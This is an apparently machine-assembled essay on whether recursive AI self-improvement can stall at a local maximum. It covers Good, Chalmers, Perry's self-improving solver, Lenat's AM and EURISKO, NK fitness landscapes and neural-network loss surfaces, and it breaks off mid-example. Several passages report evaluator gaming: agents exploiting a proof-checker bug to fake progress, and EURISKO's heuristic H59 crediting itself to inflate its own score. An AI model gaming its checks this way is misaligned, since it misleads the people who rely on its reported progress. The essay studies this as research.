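# Can Recursive Self-Improvement Get Stuck at a Local Maximum of Intelligence?

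## What does it mean for a self-improving system to be stuck?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves its own ability to make improvements, so that each gain can help produce the next. The classic statement of the idea is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

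The argument shows how one machine might design a better one, but not that a better design is always within reach. Suppose a machine in the series finds that every change it knows how to make would make it worse, although far better designs exist. Its self-improvement would stop there, but not because of the laws of physics or any limit on intelligence itself. Whether this could happen is largely a question about search.

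The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls self-improvement recursive only if the system gets "better at getting better". Engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more of the same memory would not, even though it also makes the system faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts not just a program that rewrites its own code but a whole research operation of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

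### A row of six designs

The set of all designs that a search could in principle consider is its search space. Attach a score to each design, picture the score as height, and the search space becomes a landscape. Here is a very small one, with six designs in a row:

3, 5, 8, 6, 4, 12

A program starts as the design that scores 3. It inspects nearby designs, and if it finds a better one, it turns itself into that design. At score s, it can inspect designs up to s/4 steps away on either side, rounded down, with a minimum of one step. This rule makes the process recursive because better programs can search farther.

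At 3 the program can look one step away, so it finds the 5 and becomes it. At 5 it can still look only one step away, which is enough to find the 8. At 8 its range doubles to two steps, which takes in 5 and 3 to the left and 6 and 4 to the right. All four are worse than 8, so it stops without finding the 12, which is three steps away.

A searcher's move set is the set of changes it can make in a single move, and it determines which designs count as neighbours. For the program at 8, the move set consists of shifts of one or two steps. The 8 is a local maximum because it beats every design the program can reach in one move but is worse than a design further away. The 6 and the 4 form a valley, which is the group of worse designs between a local maximum and a better peak. For this program, 8 is also a ceiling, a level that a given process cannot pass, whatever the cause.

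If we remove the design that scores 4, the row reads 3, 5, 8, 6, 12. The program climbs to 8, looks two steps to the right, and finds the 12. It makes a leap, a move to a distant design without passing through the worse one in between. A program with a fixed range of one step would have stopped at 8 in both rows. Self-improvement therefore widens the search, and in the shorter row it widens it enough. In the longer row the valley is one design too wide, because the program would have to look three steps away to find the 12, and it can look that far only once it already scores 12.

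A design is therefore a local maximum only relative to a move set. In the shorter row, the 8 traps a program that can look one step away, but not one that can look two. Real move sets are more varied. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, describes three ways AI systems might improve their successors: producing better code and hardware designs, producing better data for later systems to learn from, and dividing work among specialised agents. A system that has run out of useful changes to its code may still be able to improve its data. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess with a fixed design by learning from games against itself.

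There are two other ways out of the longer row. The first is to accept a temporary loss. The program could step down from 8 to 6 and then to 4, which is next to 12. Yampolskiy raises this possibility, noting that if the landscape contains local maxima, a self-improving system may be unable to guarantee that its intelligence never drops, even briefly. The descent is risky because the program searches less widely as it gets worse, and at 6 its range is back to a single step.

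The other way out is help from outside. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, a self-improving algorithm also searches a one-dimensional space, but it gains resources, such as computing power, over successive rounds. By the second step, its search extends past a local maximum. In the row of six, the program stuck at 8 would escape if it had enough extra computing power to look one step further.

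### Five reasons for stopping

A program that has stopped improving may have reached an absolute limit rather than a local maximum. If the last design in the original row scored 2 instead of 12, the row would be 3, 5, 8, 6, 4, 2. The program would still climb to 8 and stop, but 8 would now be the highest score in the row. In both rows, the program at 8 inspects the same four designs and finds the same scores, so it cannot determine which row it is in, and neither can an observer who records only its progress.

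Some tasks have an absolute limit on performance. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved, so a program that plays it perfectly cannot get any better at it. For intelligence in general, Genewein and colleagues use an idealised agent called AIXI as the upper bound. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and real systems could only approach it.

Diminishing returns differ from being stuck because each gain takes more effort than the last, but gains need not end. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He notes that the US regulator approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Companies still found new drugs, but they paid far more for each.

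If each generation's gain in intelligence is smaller than the last, the total can still have a ceiling, depending on how fast the gains shrink. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to only about 21%. If the gains start out much the same but shrink more slowly, as in 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number), the total eventually passes any given level, although the first doubling takes roughly 600 generations.

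A shortage of compute or data can stop a program even when an easy improvement is nearby. Suppose that inspecting a design takes computing time, and that the program has none left once it reaches 5. It then cannot inspect the 8 next to it. Genewein and colleagues' list of possible obstacles to further AI progress includes a "data wall", meaning too little good training material, and demand for money, chips and energy that outgrows the supply.

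The remaining reason a self-improving system can get stuck is its evaluator, the test or score it uses to decide whether to keep a change. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives the design worth 6 a score of 9. The program then switches to that design from the one worth 8. How far it can search depends on its real ability, so it can now see only the designs one step away, which score 8 and 4. Both are below 9, so it stops there, with a higher score but a worse design than before.

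Genewein and colleagues describe a similar result in an experiment where a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others soon used the trick on other unsolved problems. A score that counted accepted proofs would have risen without any mathematical progress.

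Each of these conditions needs a different remedy. Adding computing power fixes a shortage of it, brings smaller and smaller gains under diminishing returns, and achieves nothing at an absolute limit. At a local maximum, it helps only if it extends the search across the valley. With a faulty evaluator, it may do harm, because a longer search has more chances to find the errors in the test.

It can be hard to tell from a record of progress which condition a system is in. Yampolskiy imagines a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied repeatedly to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. The early figures suggest diminishing returns, but the compiler may have reached a local maximum. It may have applied every optimization it contains, while a much faster version exists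 that depends on one it lacks.

### Chalmers's analysis

Good moves quickly from one better machine to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers broke the argument into steps to show where it might fail. He supposed that a first AI system is more intelligent than any human and exceeds its creator by a margin δ (delta). If each system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then after enough generations there will be a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

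The "if" depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The conclusion would still follow if the thesis failed after, for example, a hundred generations, provided that a hundred increases of δ are enough for superintelligence.

In the row of six designs, something like the thesis holds at first and then fails abruptly. The program's first move raises its score by 67% and its second by 60%, but it makes no third move. Anyone who had measured only the first two moves would have had good reason to expect further gains.

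Thorstad makes the same kind of complaint about Chalmers's evidence. Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing, with a seemingly small advantage in design ability over an average human, designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single early point in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, though they show only that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false.

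Chalmers reports a parody that shows the gap in Good's reasoning. A teacher in one of his audiences proposed a "superteacher", trained to surpass all existing teachers. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Chalmers explains in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better. The argument for machines needs a reason to think that design differs from teaching in this respect.

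Chalmers describes three groups of obstacles that might prevent an intelligence explosion. Structural obstacles are features of the landscape. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish. Correlation obstacles arise when one ability grows without bringing other important abilities with it. Manifestation obstacles prevent systems from using a capacity they have, and include disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought failures of motivation were the most likely to stop an explosion. A faulty evaluator does not obviously fit any of these groups, but it resembles a correlation obstacle because one quantity rises while the quantity of interest does not.

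Chalmers lists local maxima among the structural obstacles and, in one paragraph, gives two reasons for thinking they are less serious than they look. First, intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions, and so an enormous number of possible paths. A landscape with thousands of directions may allow a way around a valley that would be unavoidable along a single row, though how often it does is a separate mathematical question. Second, designers can go beyond gradual hill-climbing by "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising region some distance away and going straight to it.

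This reply is reasonable but modest. Hill-leaping requires that the designer can detect the distant region, and the program at 8 cannot detect the 12. Only evidence about actual leaps could settle whether greater intelligence extends a designer's view faster than the valleys widen. Chalmers also allows that some regions may be unreachable even by climbing and leaping together. He claims that these methods can at least take AI far beyond ordinary human capacities. A self-improving system could therefore get stuck at a local maximum and still be far more intelligent than any human.

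When Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis and the structure of intelligence space. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on those two issues.

### If intelligence is not a single height

So far each design has had one score. Chalmers recognised that "intelligence" might not name a single measurable quantity, and he restated his argument without it. The new version uses an ability G that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and an ability H that people care about, such as scientific skill. An explosion in G requires that a system with more G be better, in at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G. The link between G and H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G high enough to guarantee it.

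A correlation obstacle occurs when that link between G and H fails, so the system explodes in one ability but not in others. For example, its programming might improve without limit while its ability to resolve social problems stays the same. Chalmers replies that even if G does not lead to H directly, it may be enough for G to lead to the ability to build other systems that have H. A superb programmer with no gift for science might still write a program that is good at science.

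When a system has several abilities, it is also harder to say what counts as an improvement. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and he maintains that every change trades a gain in some areas for a loss in others. That seems too strong, since a program that gives the same answers in half the time has lost nothing. But the comparison is still difficult for general-purpose systems. Suppose a system scores 8 at chess and 3 at poker, and the only change within its reach would give it 6 at chess and 9 at poker. An evaluator that counts only chess would reject the change, as would a rule that forbids any loss, and the system would be stuck. An evaluator that averages the two scores would accept it, because the average rises from 5.5 to 7.5.

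Genewein and colleagues measure intelligence with a single number, the Legg-Hutter score, which is average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. They add that a real system's abilities may be "jagged", far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others, so an average can rise while particular abilities do not improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the feedback between AI capability and AI research mathematically, avoids this problem by tracking only research capability, a variable it describes as "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

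Without a single measure of intelligence, saying that a system is stuck requires specifying which abilities have stopped improving, by what test, and given what possible changes. The ability to design better systems is especially important because it can lead to improvements in the others. A system that has stopped improving at poker may still build a successor that plays well if its design ability keeps growing. If its design ability stalls, the system can no longer restart progress in its other abilities on its own.

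## What happened to the first programs built to improve themselves?

R. Michael Perry entered graduate school at the University of Colorado in 1976 with his dissertation topic already chosen, a program that would improve its own intelligence. He had thought of snowballing self-improvement in high school, around 1965, the year Good published his version of the idea. Perry built the program and received his doctorate in 1984, but the program stopped improving itself after two or three rounds. He described the attempt in *In Search of the Spike*, a 1999 article in the magazine Cryonics.

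### Perry's solver

Perry wanted a problem format so general that "find a better problem solver" would be just another problem. Each problem had four parts:

- The seed was an object to start from.
- The productions program generated new objects, beginning with the seed. It offered the solver menus of alternatives, and the solver chose among them.
- The termination program put an object into finished form as a candidate solution.
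- The evaluator program gave each candidate a numerical rating, usually between 0 and 1.

The solver searched for the candidate with the highest rating and kept finding better ones for as long as it ran. Perry, too, thought of this as climbing a landscape. A smarter solver would make better choices from the menus and find highly rated candidates sooner.

One of his test problems was the travelling-salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits every city in a region. A candidate is a list of cities in order, and shorter tours get higher ratings. Tours differ gradually in length, so a solver can make progress without finding the best one. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is either right or wrong, so a solver that gets only ratings of 1 or 0 may search for a long time without any measurable progress.

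For the problem Perry cared about most, the objects were solvers written in the programming language Lisp. The evaluator was what he called an "IQ test", which averaged a solver's performance over a set of computer-generated problems. A longer test gave a more reliable score but took more time. Perry generally used the solver itself as the seed, so it searched for an upgrade starting from its own code. He then set the upgraded solver to work on itself in the same way.

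The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX 11-780, a late-1970s computer. It produced a solver with a higher IQ score and a different mix of heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems. After two or three rounds, Perry's solver could not improve itself further in the time allowed. He was sure it had no practical value.

The gains were real but small. Perry compared an original solver with an improved one on a travelling-salesman problem that he had kept out of the IQ test. The improved solver usually found a shorter tour in the same number of steps. But some steps took more machine time than others, and when Perry counted time instead of steps, the improved solver was clearly better only if it started from a naive heuristic rather than a more advanced one.

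Perry's theory implied that no local maximum could trap the search forever. Given unlimited time to search and test, the solvers would approach the best possible one. On that view, this solver lacked computing time, like the program in the first section that didn't have enough to inspect the design next to it. But the theory's guarantee is weak. Perry himself pointed out that a program generating random text would eventually produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the search needs that kind of luck to cross a valley, it is in practice stuck at a local maximum.

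More computing power would have helped settle the question. Perry estimated that the PC on his desk in 1999 was about 10,000 times as powerful as the VAX, and he intended to try the experiment on it. If the experiment had got only a round or two further on the PC, lack of time would have been a much less convincing explanation.

Perry had also found a flaw in the snowball argument. Suppose that Pete is a solver, and that Joe is the smarter solver Pete becomes after 24 hours of self-improvement. If a problem takes Joe a month, Pete can spend a day turning itself into Joe and then a month solving the problem, so it finishes only a day later. Joe's advantage matters on short problems but hardly at all on long ones, because Pete could already improve itself. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had warned in 1968 that self-improving machines could enter a "spiral of acceleration" that would be hard to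 restrain, but Perry now thought that the spiral had a built-in restraint.

The flaw is real, but it limits only the gap between Pete and Joe. Both could still improve enormously if, for example, one day of self-improvement made a solver a thousand times faster. Whether there is a ceiling depends on whether further days of self-improvement would bring further gains. Perry's argument doesn't cover this, but in his experiment the gains soon ran out.

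### Finney's two explanations

A few weeks after the article appeared, the programmer Hal Finney discussed it in a post to an email list, *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999). He described the process as a doctor working on a patient. The two start out as identical programs. The doctor changes the patient, tests its IQ and keeps the changes that work, and then a copy of the improved patient replaces the doctor. Finney saw two possible reasons why the new doctor soon ran out of improvements.

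The first was a local optimum. The program had refined one kind of solution as far as it could, and its heuristics could not take it to a different part of the search space. Finney thought this was easy to recognise in a program far less intelligent than its observers, because they can think of strategies it never tries. It is much harder to recognise in a system at least as intelligent as a human, because people would have to think of a design that may be beyond human imagination. Finney suspected that humans are "just as limited as Mike's little Lisp programs".

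Finney concluded that a self-improving system is certain to escape only if the landscape is shaped so that, at every local optimum, the system is already smart enough to find a way out. The row of designs with the narrow valley meets this condition, but the row with the wide valley does not. He did not know how to find out which kind of landscape real AI systems face.

His second explanation was that a program gets more complicated as it gets smarter, which makes it harder for the program to understand itself. Finney defined the "intelligence gain" of a change as the percentage increase in the program's intelligence divided by the percentage increase in its complexity. If a program becomes 50% smarter and only 25% more complicated, the gain is 2, and each step makes a bigger one possible. If becoming X% smarter means becoming 2X% more complicated, the gain is 0.5, and the problem gets harder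 faster than the program gets smarter.

The difference grows quickly over repeated rounds. After three rounds at the first rate, a program is about 3.4 times as smart and twice as complicated. With a gain of 0.5, a program that gets 10% smarter in each of ten rounds ends up 2.6 times as smart but 6.2 times as complicated. Finney saw no reason for the gain to stay constant as a program went from below human intelligence to far above it. A program could improve rapidly for a long time and then reach a stretch where the gain was well below 1.

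A low gain indicates diminishing returns rather than a local maximum, and Perry's two or three rounds are too few to tell the two apart. Finney also had no measurements of how complicated the solvers were, and complexity does not always make a program harder to improve. A program made of separate modules can double in length without any one module becoming harder to improve.

Finney warned against generalising from this failure, because Perry's program had few tricks, started from a simple seed and could change itself only in limited ways. The warning seems right, since the experiment shows that self-improvement can work for a few rounds and then stop, but not that a program with more ways to change itself would stop too.

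### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built two programs with a much larger stock of moves. The first, AM (Automated Mathematician), was the subject of his 1976 dissertation. It began with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. The journalist George Johnson describes in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) how one discovery led to another. AM arrived at the natural numbers, then addition, then multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and applying it to multiplication produced the concept of divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

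After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce nonsense, such as a definition of numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets did not suit the arithmetic AM had since discovered. He added some new heuristics by hand, and the share of good concepts rose slightly.

AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics. Lenat designed its successor to change both, and he reported the results in 1983. He explains in *EURISKO* that the new program stored every heuristic, like every other concept, as a record divided into labelled slots. One slot, called Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000. Because heuristics were concepts too, a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics.

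In one case, a heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often been used successfully. EURISKO applied it to another heuristic, H12, by making a copy in which the conditions were joined by "or" instead of "and". The copy's conditions were met far more often than H12's, but it was never actually relevant in any additional cases, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, recorded how they performed, and kept one of them and a variant of another. One of the two it kept was a rule never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

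EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament for Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 adjustable features, so trying every combination was impossible. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game and gave EURISKO a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had also arrived at about twenty huge ships when they used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet. EURISKO altered its fleet, simulated battles (about 10,000, according to Johnson) and turned the results into new heuristics.

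The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of the other players brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships but destroyed all twenty enemy ships, and it won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

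The human players and the designers' model had settled on fleets of about twenty big ships, which looks like a local maximum. EURISKO started near the same design and moved away from it. Some changes were gradual, such as a steady shift from agility to armour. Others came from lucky accidents, as when a tiny lifeboat survived a lost battle because nothing could hit it. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Lenat treated such a cycle as the equivalent of a local maximum, and EURISKO tried a very different fleet next.

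The second victory is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because what EURISKO had learned in one search made the next search faster. The organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, and Lenat said that in the first year a week would not have been enough time to find a winning fleet. But some heuristics from 1981 still applied, including one for choosing nearly extreme designs over completely extreme ones.

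EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours to design its fleets. About every 12 hours, Lenat read through the results, removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%.

In a simulation of biological evolution, EURISKO learned heuristics that helped it change several traits at once. If two changes had often appeared together in successful animals, the program became more likely to make them together. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, whiter fur and smaller ears. Lenat reports that the simulated animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly under these heuristics. Combining several changes can carry a program across a valley that would stop it if it made them one at a time, although Lenat did not test whether this landscape had valleys.

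EURISKO also ran into trouble with its evaluator. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999 because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture. Heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he put a small part of the program where they could not alter it. This stopped the cheating, but EURISKO could no longer improve that part of itself.

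### Why did the discoveries slow down?

EURISKO did much worse outside war games and circuit design, the two fields where Lenat thought it had found valuable heuristics. In one project, it considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics. Two hundred were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

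Its attempts to rewrite its own code went worse. Lenat had stored the program's control procedures in a form it could edit, and its edits to them always caused bugs. Elsewhere in its code, it replaced a slower equality test with a faster one. A few of these replacements were improvements, but most introduced errors. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, in which almost any random change does damage. In landscape terms, nearly every neighbour of a working program is worse than the program.

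In his dissertation, Lenat had blamed AM's decline on its inability to create new heuristics. After several years of work on EURISKO, he instead favoured an explanation based on how the programs stored their ideas. AM stored its mathematical concepts as Lisp code, and many basic mathematical ideas can be written very briefly in Lisp, so a small edit to one useful concept often produced another. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits stopped producing useful concepts. This resembles Finney's second explanation, in which complexity grows faster than the ability to handle it.

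Heuristics were worse still, because some filled more than a page of code, and edits to them almost always produced rubbish. Over several years Lenat divided that code among more and more specialised slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of edit then began to produce useful heuristics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), also give representation a crucial role in forming theories. The improvement after Lenat's redesign is the most useful result from either program for the question of local maxima. Largely the same heuristics were possible before and after the redesign, but different ones were now a single edit apart. EURISKO could sometimes create new kinds of slot itself, though Lenat did much of the redesign.

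Ken Haase rebuilt parts of both programs at MIT and reached a related conclusion in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He argued that a discovery program gets stuck if it cannot use its new concepts to make further discoveries. His main example is the heuristic that led to AM's most important advance, the discovery of numbers. The heuristic converted all lists of the same size into one standard list, so that every list of three items, for example, became the same "three". It was never useful again, because it could detect only a few simple relationships between lists and the standard lists it created had no structure for it to work on.

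Lenat later offered another explanation. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich quotes him and Edward Feigenbaum as concluding that the programs were ultimately limited by their lack of the enormous stock of everyday knowledge that people share, rather than by computing time, as the two had expected, or by the need for new representations. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), by Lenat and Feigenbaum, argues that intelligent systems need such knowledge in unfamiliar situations, where they have to fall back on general facts or draw analogies with distant subjects, which is one way to make a leap.

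Dietterich objected that nobody had tested any of these explanations properly. He hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to generate a space full of interesting mathematics, so that neither the heuristics nor the Lisp representation mattered much. As evidence he cited Weimin Shen of Carnegie Mellon University, who had applied a set of operators by brute force and rediscovered many of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms. If Dietterich was right, AM's early success reflected its starting point more than its ability to discover things, and its first 200 discoveries were a poor guide to what would come next.

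AM and EURISKO seem to have stalled more from a lack of useful moves than from being trapped at a local maximum. AM kept proposing new concepts, but fewer and fewer were good, and adding a few heuristics helped a little. EURISKO's search for heuristics improved when Lenat changed how it stored them. Even so, a program that needs its author to supply better moves is stuck without that help. Today's language-model agents that rewrite their own code start with far more knowledge of programming than EURISKO had.

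Researchers can now test some of these explanations on the original program. After Lenat's death, a programmer found the source code of AM and EURISKO in an archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected it during his lifetime. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how the search began with a list of file names in Lenat's dissertation. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, is a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system Lenat used. Neither source reports an experiment on why progress slowed. A useful experiment would run EURISKO for much longer than Lenat could, with nobody weeding out its bad heuristics, and record whether each new heuristic made the next one easier to find.

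## Are traps common in very large search spaces?

Chalmers hoped that the many dimensions of intelligence space would offer ways around its valleys. Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, two founders of evolutionary theory, had already disagreed about the same idea. Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, thought a species would face a huge number of peaks separated by valleys. Fisher thought peaks would be rare, because a peak has to be higher than its surroundings in every dimension, which becomes less likely as dimensions are added. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) uses a very simple landscape to show that each of them was partly right.

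### Random scores

Suppose a design consists of N yes-or-no features, so there are 2^N possible designs. If a searcher can change one feature at a time, every design has N neighbours. Suppose also that each design has a random score, independent of the others. Among a design and its N neighbours, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that a design is a local maximum is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of local maxima is therefore 2^N/(N + 1).

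With 20 features there are 1,048,576 designs, and each has a 1 in 21 chance of being a local maximum. We should therefore expect about 49,900 local maxima, only one of which is the best design. With 40 features the chance falls to 1 in 41, but the expected number of local maxima rises to about 27 billion. As Fisher argued, any given design is less likely to be a peak when there are more dimensions. But the number of designs grows much faster than the chance shrinks, so the number of peaks of the kind Wright described still increases.

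A climber on this landscape gets stuck after very few steps. At a random starting design, about half of the neighbours are better. Each move to a random better neighbour cuts the share of designs that would be better still by about half on average. Once that share is well below 1/N, the climber probably has no better neighbour left. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average number of steps grows only as the natural logarithm of N, which is about 3 steps for 20 features and 14 for a million. A greedy climber, which always moves to its best neighbour, stops after about 1.7 steps on average in any large space.

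These climbs end at designs that are good but far from the best. With 20 features, the random climber ends up in roughly the top 3% of designs, with more than 30,000 better ones above it.

Extra dimensions do create uphill routes of the kind Chalmers had in mind. Hwang and colleagues describe results showing that, in a very large space, a route that never goes downhill almost always exists from a design in the worst 11% or so to the best design, if the two differ in every feature. The route may involve changing some features and later changing them back. But a climber that sees only neighbouring designs cannot tell which uphill step belongs to the route, and it usually takes a different one and gets stuck.

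### How interactions create peaks

In a random landscape, changing one feature gives a score unrelated to the old one. Measurements on real organisms and proteins suggest that their landscapes are less rugged. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets us adjust the ruggedness. Each of N features adds an amount to the score that depends on its own state and the states of K other features. If K is 0, each feature has a best setting regardless of the rest, so there is only one peak. If K is N − 1, each feature's contribution depends on all the others, and the landscape is completely random.

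Two interacting features are enough to make a trap. Suppose one part of a program writes files and another part reads them. The program scores 5 with an old file format and would score 8 with a new one. Changing only the writer or only the reader breaks the program and drops its score to 1, so a searcher that changes one part at a time is stuck at 5. Kaznatcheev (2013) explains in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that a landscape can have several peaks only if at least one pair of features interacts in this way.

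Such a pair does not guarantee a trap, because a third feature may provide a way around it. The program might add a converter that translates between the two formats, change its writer and reader one at a time, and then delete the converter. If each step raised the score, the searcher would never have to accept a lower one.

In *Local Optima Networks*, Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014) counted every local maximum in NK landscapes with 18 features. They averaged the counts over 30 landscapes for each value of K.

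| K (other features that affect each one) | Average number of local maxima |
|---|---|
| 2 | 43 |
| 4 | 221 |
| 8 | 1,669 |
| 12 | 5,270 |
| 17 | 13,801 |

The last figure almost exactly matches the formula for random landscapes. All these landscapes have 18 dimensions and 262,144 designs, so the differences come entirely from the interactions.

The number of peaks also depends on which features interact. Hwang and colleagues found that for a given K, landscapes with separate blocks of interacting features have the most peaks, while in one strongly hierarchical arrangement the number of peaks levels off as features are added. The first result is surprising because engineers usually like modular designs, but a landscape with many peaks can still be easy to search. Suppose 20 features are divided into four independent blocks of five. Each block has about 5.3 peaks on average, and any combination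 of one peak from each block is a peak of the whole landscape, which makes about 809. But a searcher that knows which features belong to each block can test all 32 settings of each one and find the best design in the entire space after 128 tests.

### Why training a neural network rarely gets stuck

The most encouraging evidence for Chalmers's view comes from neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Lower loss is better, so a trap here is a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. Researchers long feared that training would get stuck in bad local minima.

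Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that bad local minima are rare in very large search spaces. At a point where the loss has no slope, it may curve upward or downward in each direction. If it curves upward in every direction, the point is a local minimum. If it curves upward in some directions and downward in others, the point is a saddle point, and training can escape. If each direction were equally likely to curve either way, independently of the others, 20 directions would all curve upward about once in a million times. The directions are not independent, but the theory of random smooth functions of many variables leads to a similar conclusion, that nearly all the flat points with high loss are saddle points and the local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

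Dauphin and colleagues checked this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. As the theory predicted, flat points with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. They also found that saddle points tend to be surrounded by wide plateaus, where training slows so much that it seems to have reached a local minimum. So when the loss stops falling, there may still be a shallow way down.

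Later experiments found that good solutions are often connected. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) describes a way to join separately trained networks by a path with a single bend, along which accuracy hardly changes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the networks on such a path make different predictions on new data, so they are not just the same network with its parts relabelled.

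Researchers have since qualified both findings. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) shows that the methods used to look for flat points often get stuck in local minima of their own, where the loss still has a slope, so some of the reported flat points may not have been flat. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) reports that bad local minima are easy to find if one looks for them deliberately, including some where a network does no better than a simple linear model. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves that bad local minima exist even in many networks with more weights than they need.

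*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) states that the results on connected solutions apply at least to solutions that gradient-based training discovers. *Model Merging* (2026), a recent review, notes that the evidence against bad valleys does not amount to a general theorem about deep networks. So bad traps exist in weight space, but ordinary training seldom ends in one.

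This is weak evidence about the space of architectures and learning algorithms. Weights can change by tiny amounts, and a single calculation gives the slope of the loss for every weight at once. Programs change only in discrete steps, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. Similarly, EURISKO's edits to its own control procedures always caused bugs. Hwang and colleagues make a related point about biology, noting that Fisher's argument works for smooth functions but doesn't account for genes changing in discrete steps.

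Even perfect training finds only the best weights for one architecture. When one network reaches zero loss, a different architecture might learn the same task from a tenth of the data. A self-improving system could therefore train each of its successors without difficulty and still be stuck at a local maximum in the space of designs.

### When the nearest peak is too far away

Search can also fail without getting trapped. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) distinguish stopping at the wrong peak from taking exponentially long to reach any peak, which can happen even if there is only one peak.

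A tiny example has three features, each either 0 or 1. List the eight designs in this order and give them scores from 0 to 7:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

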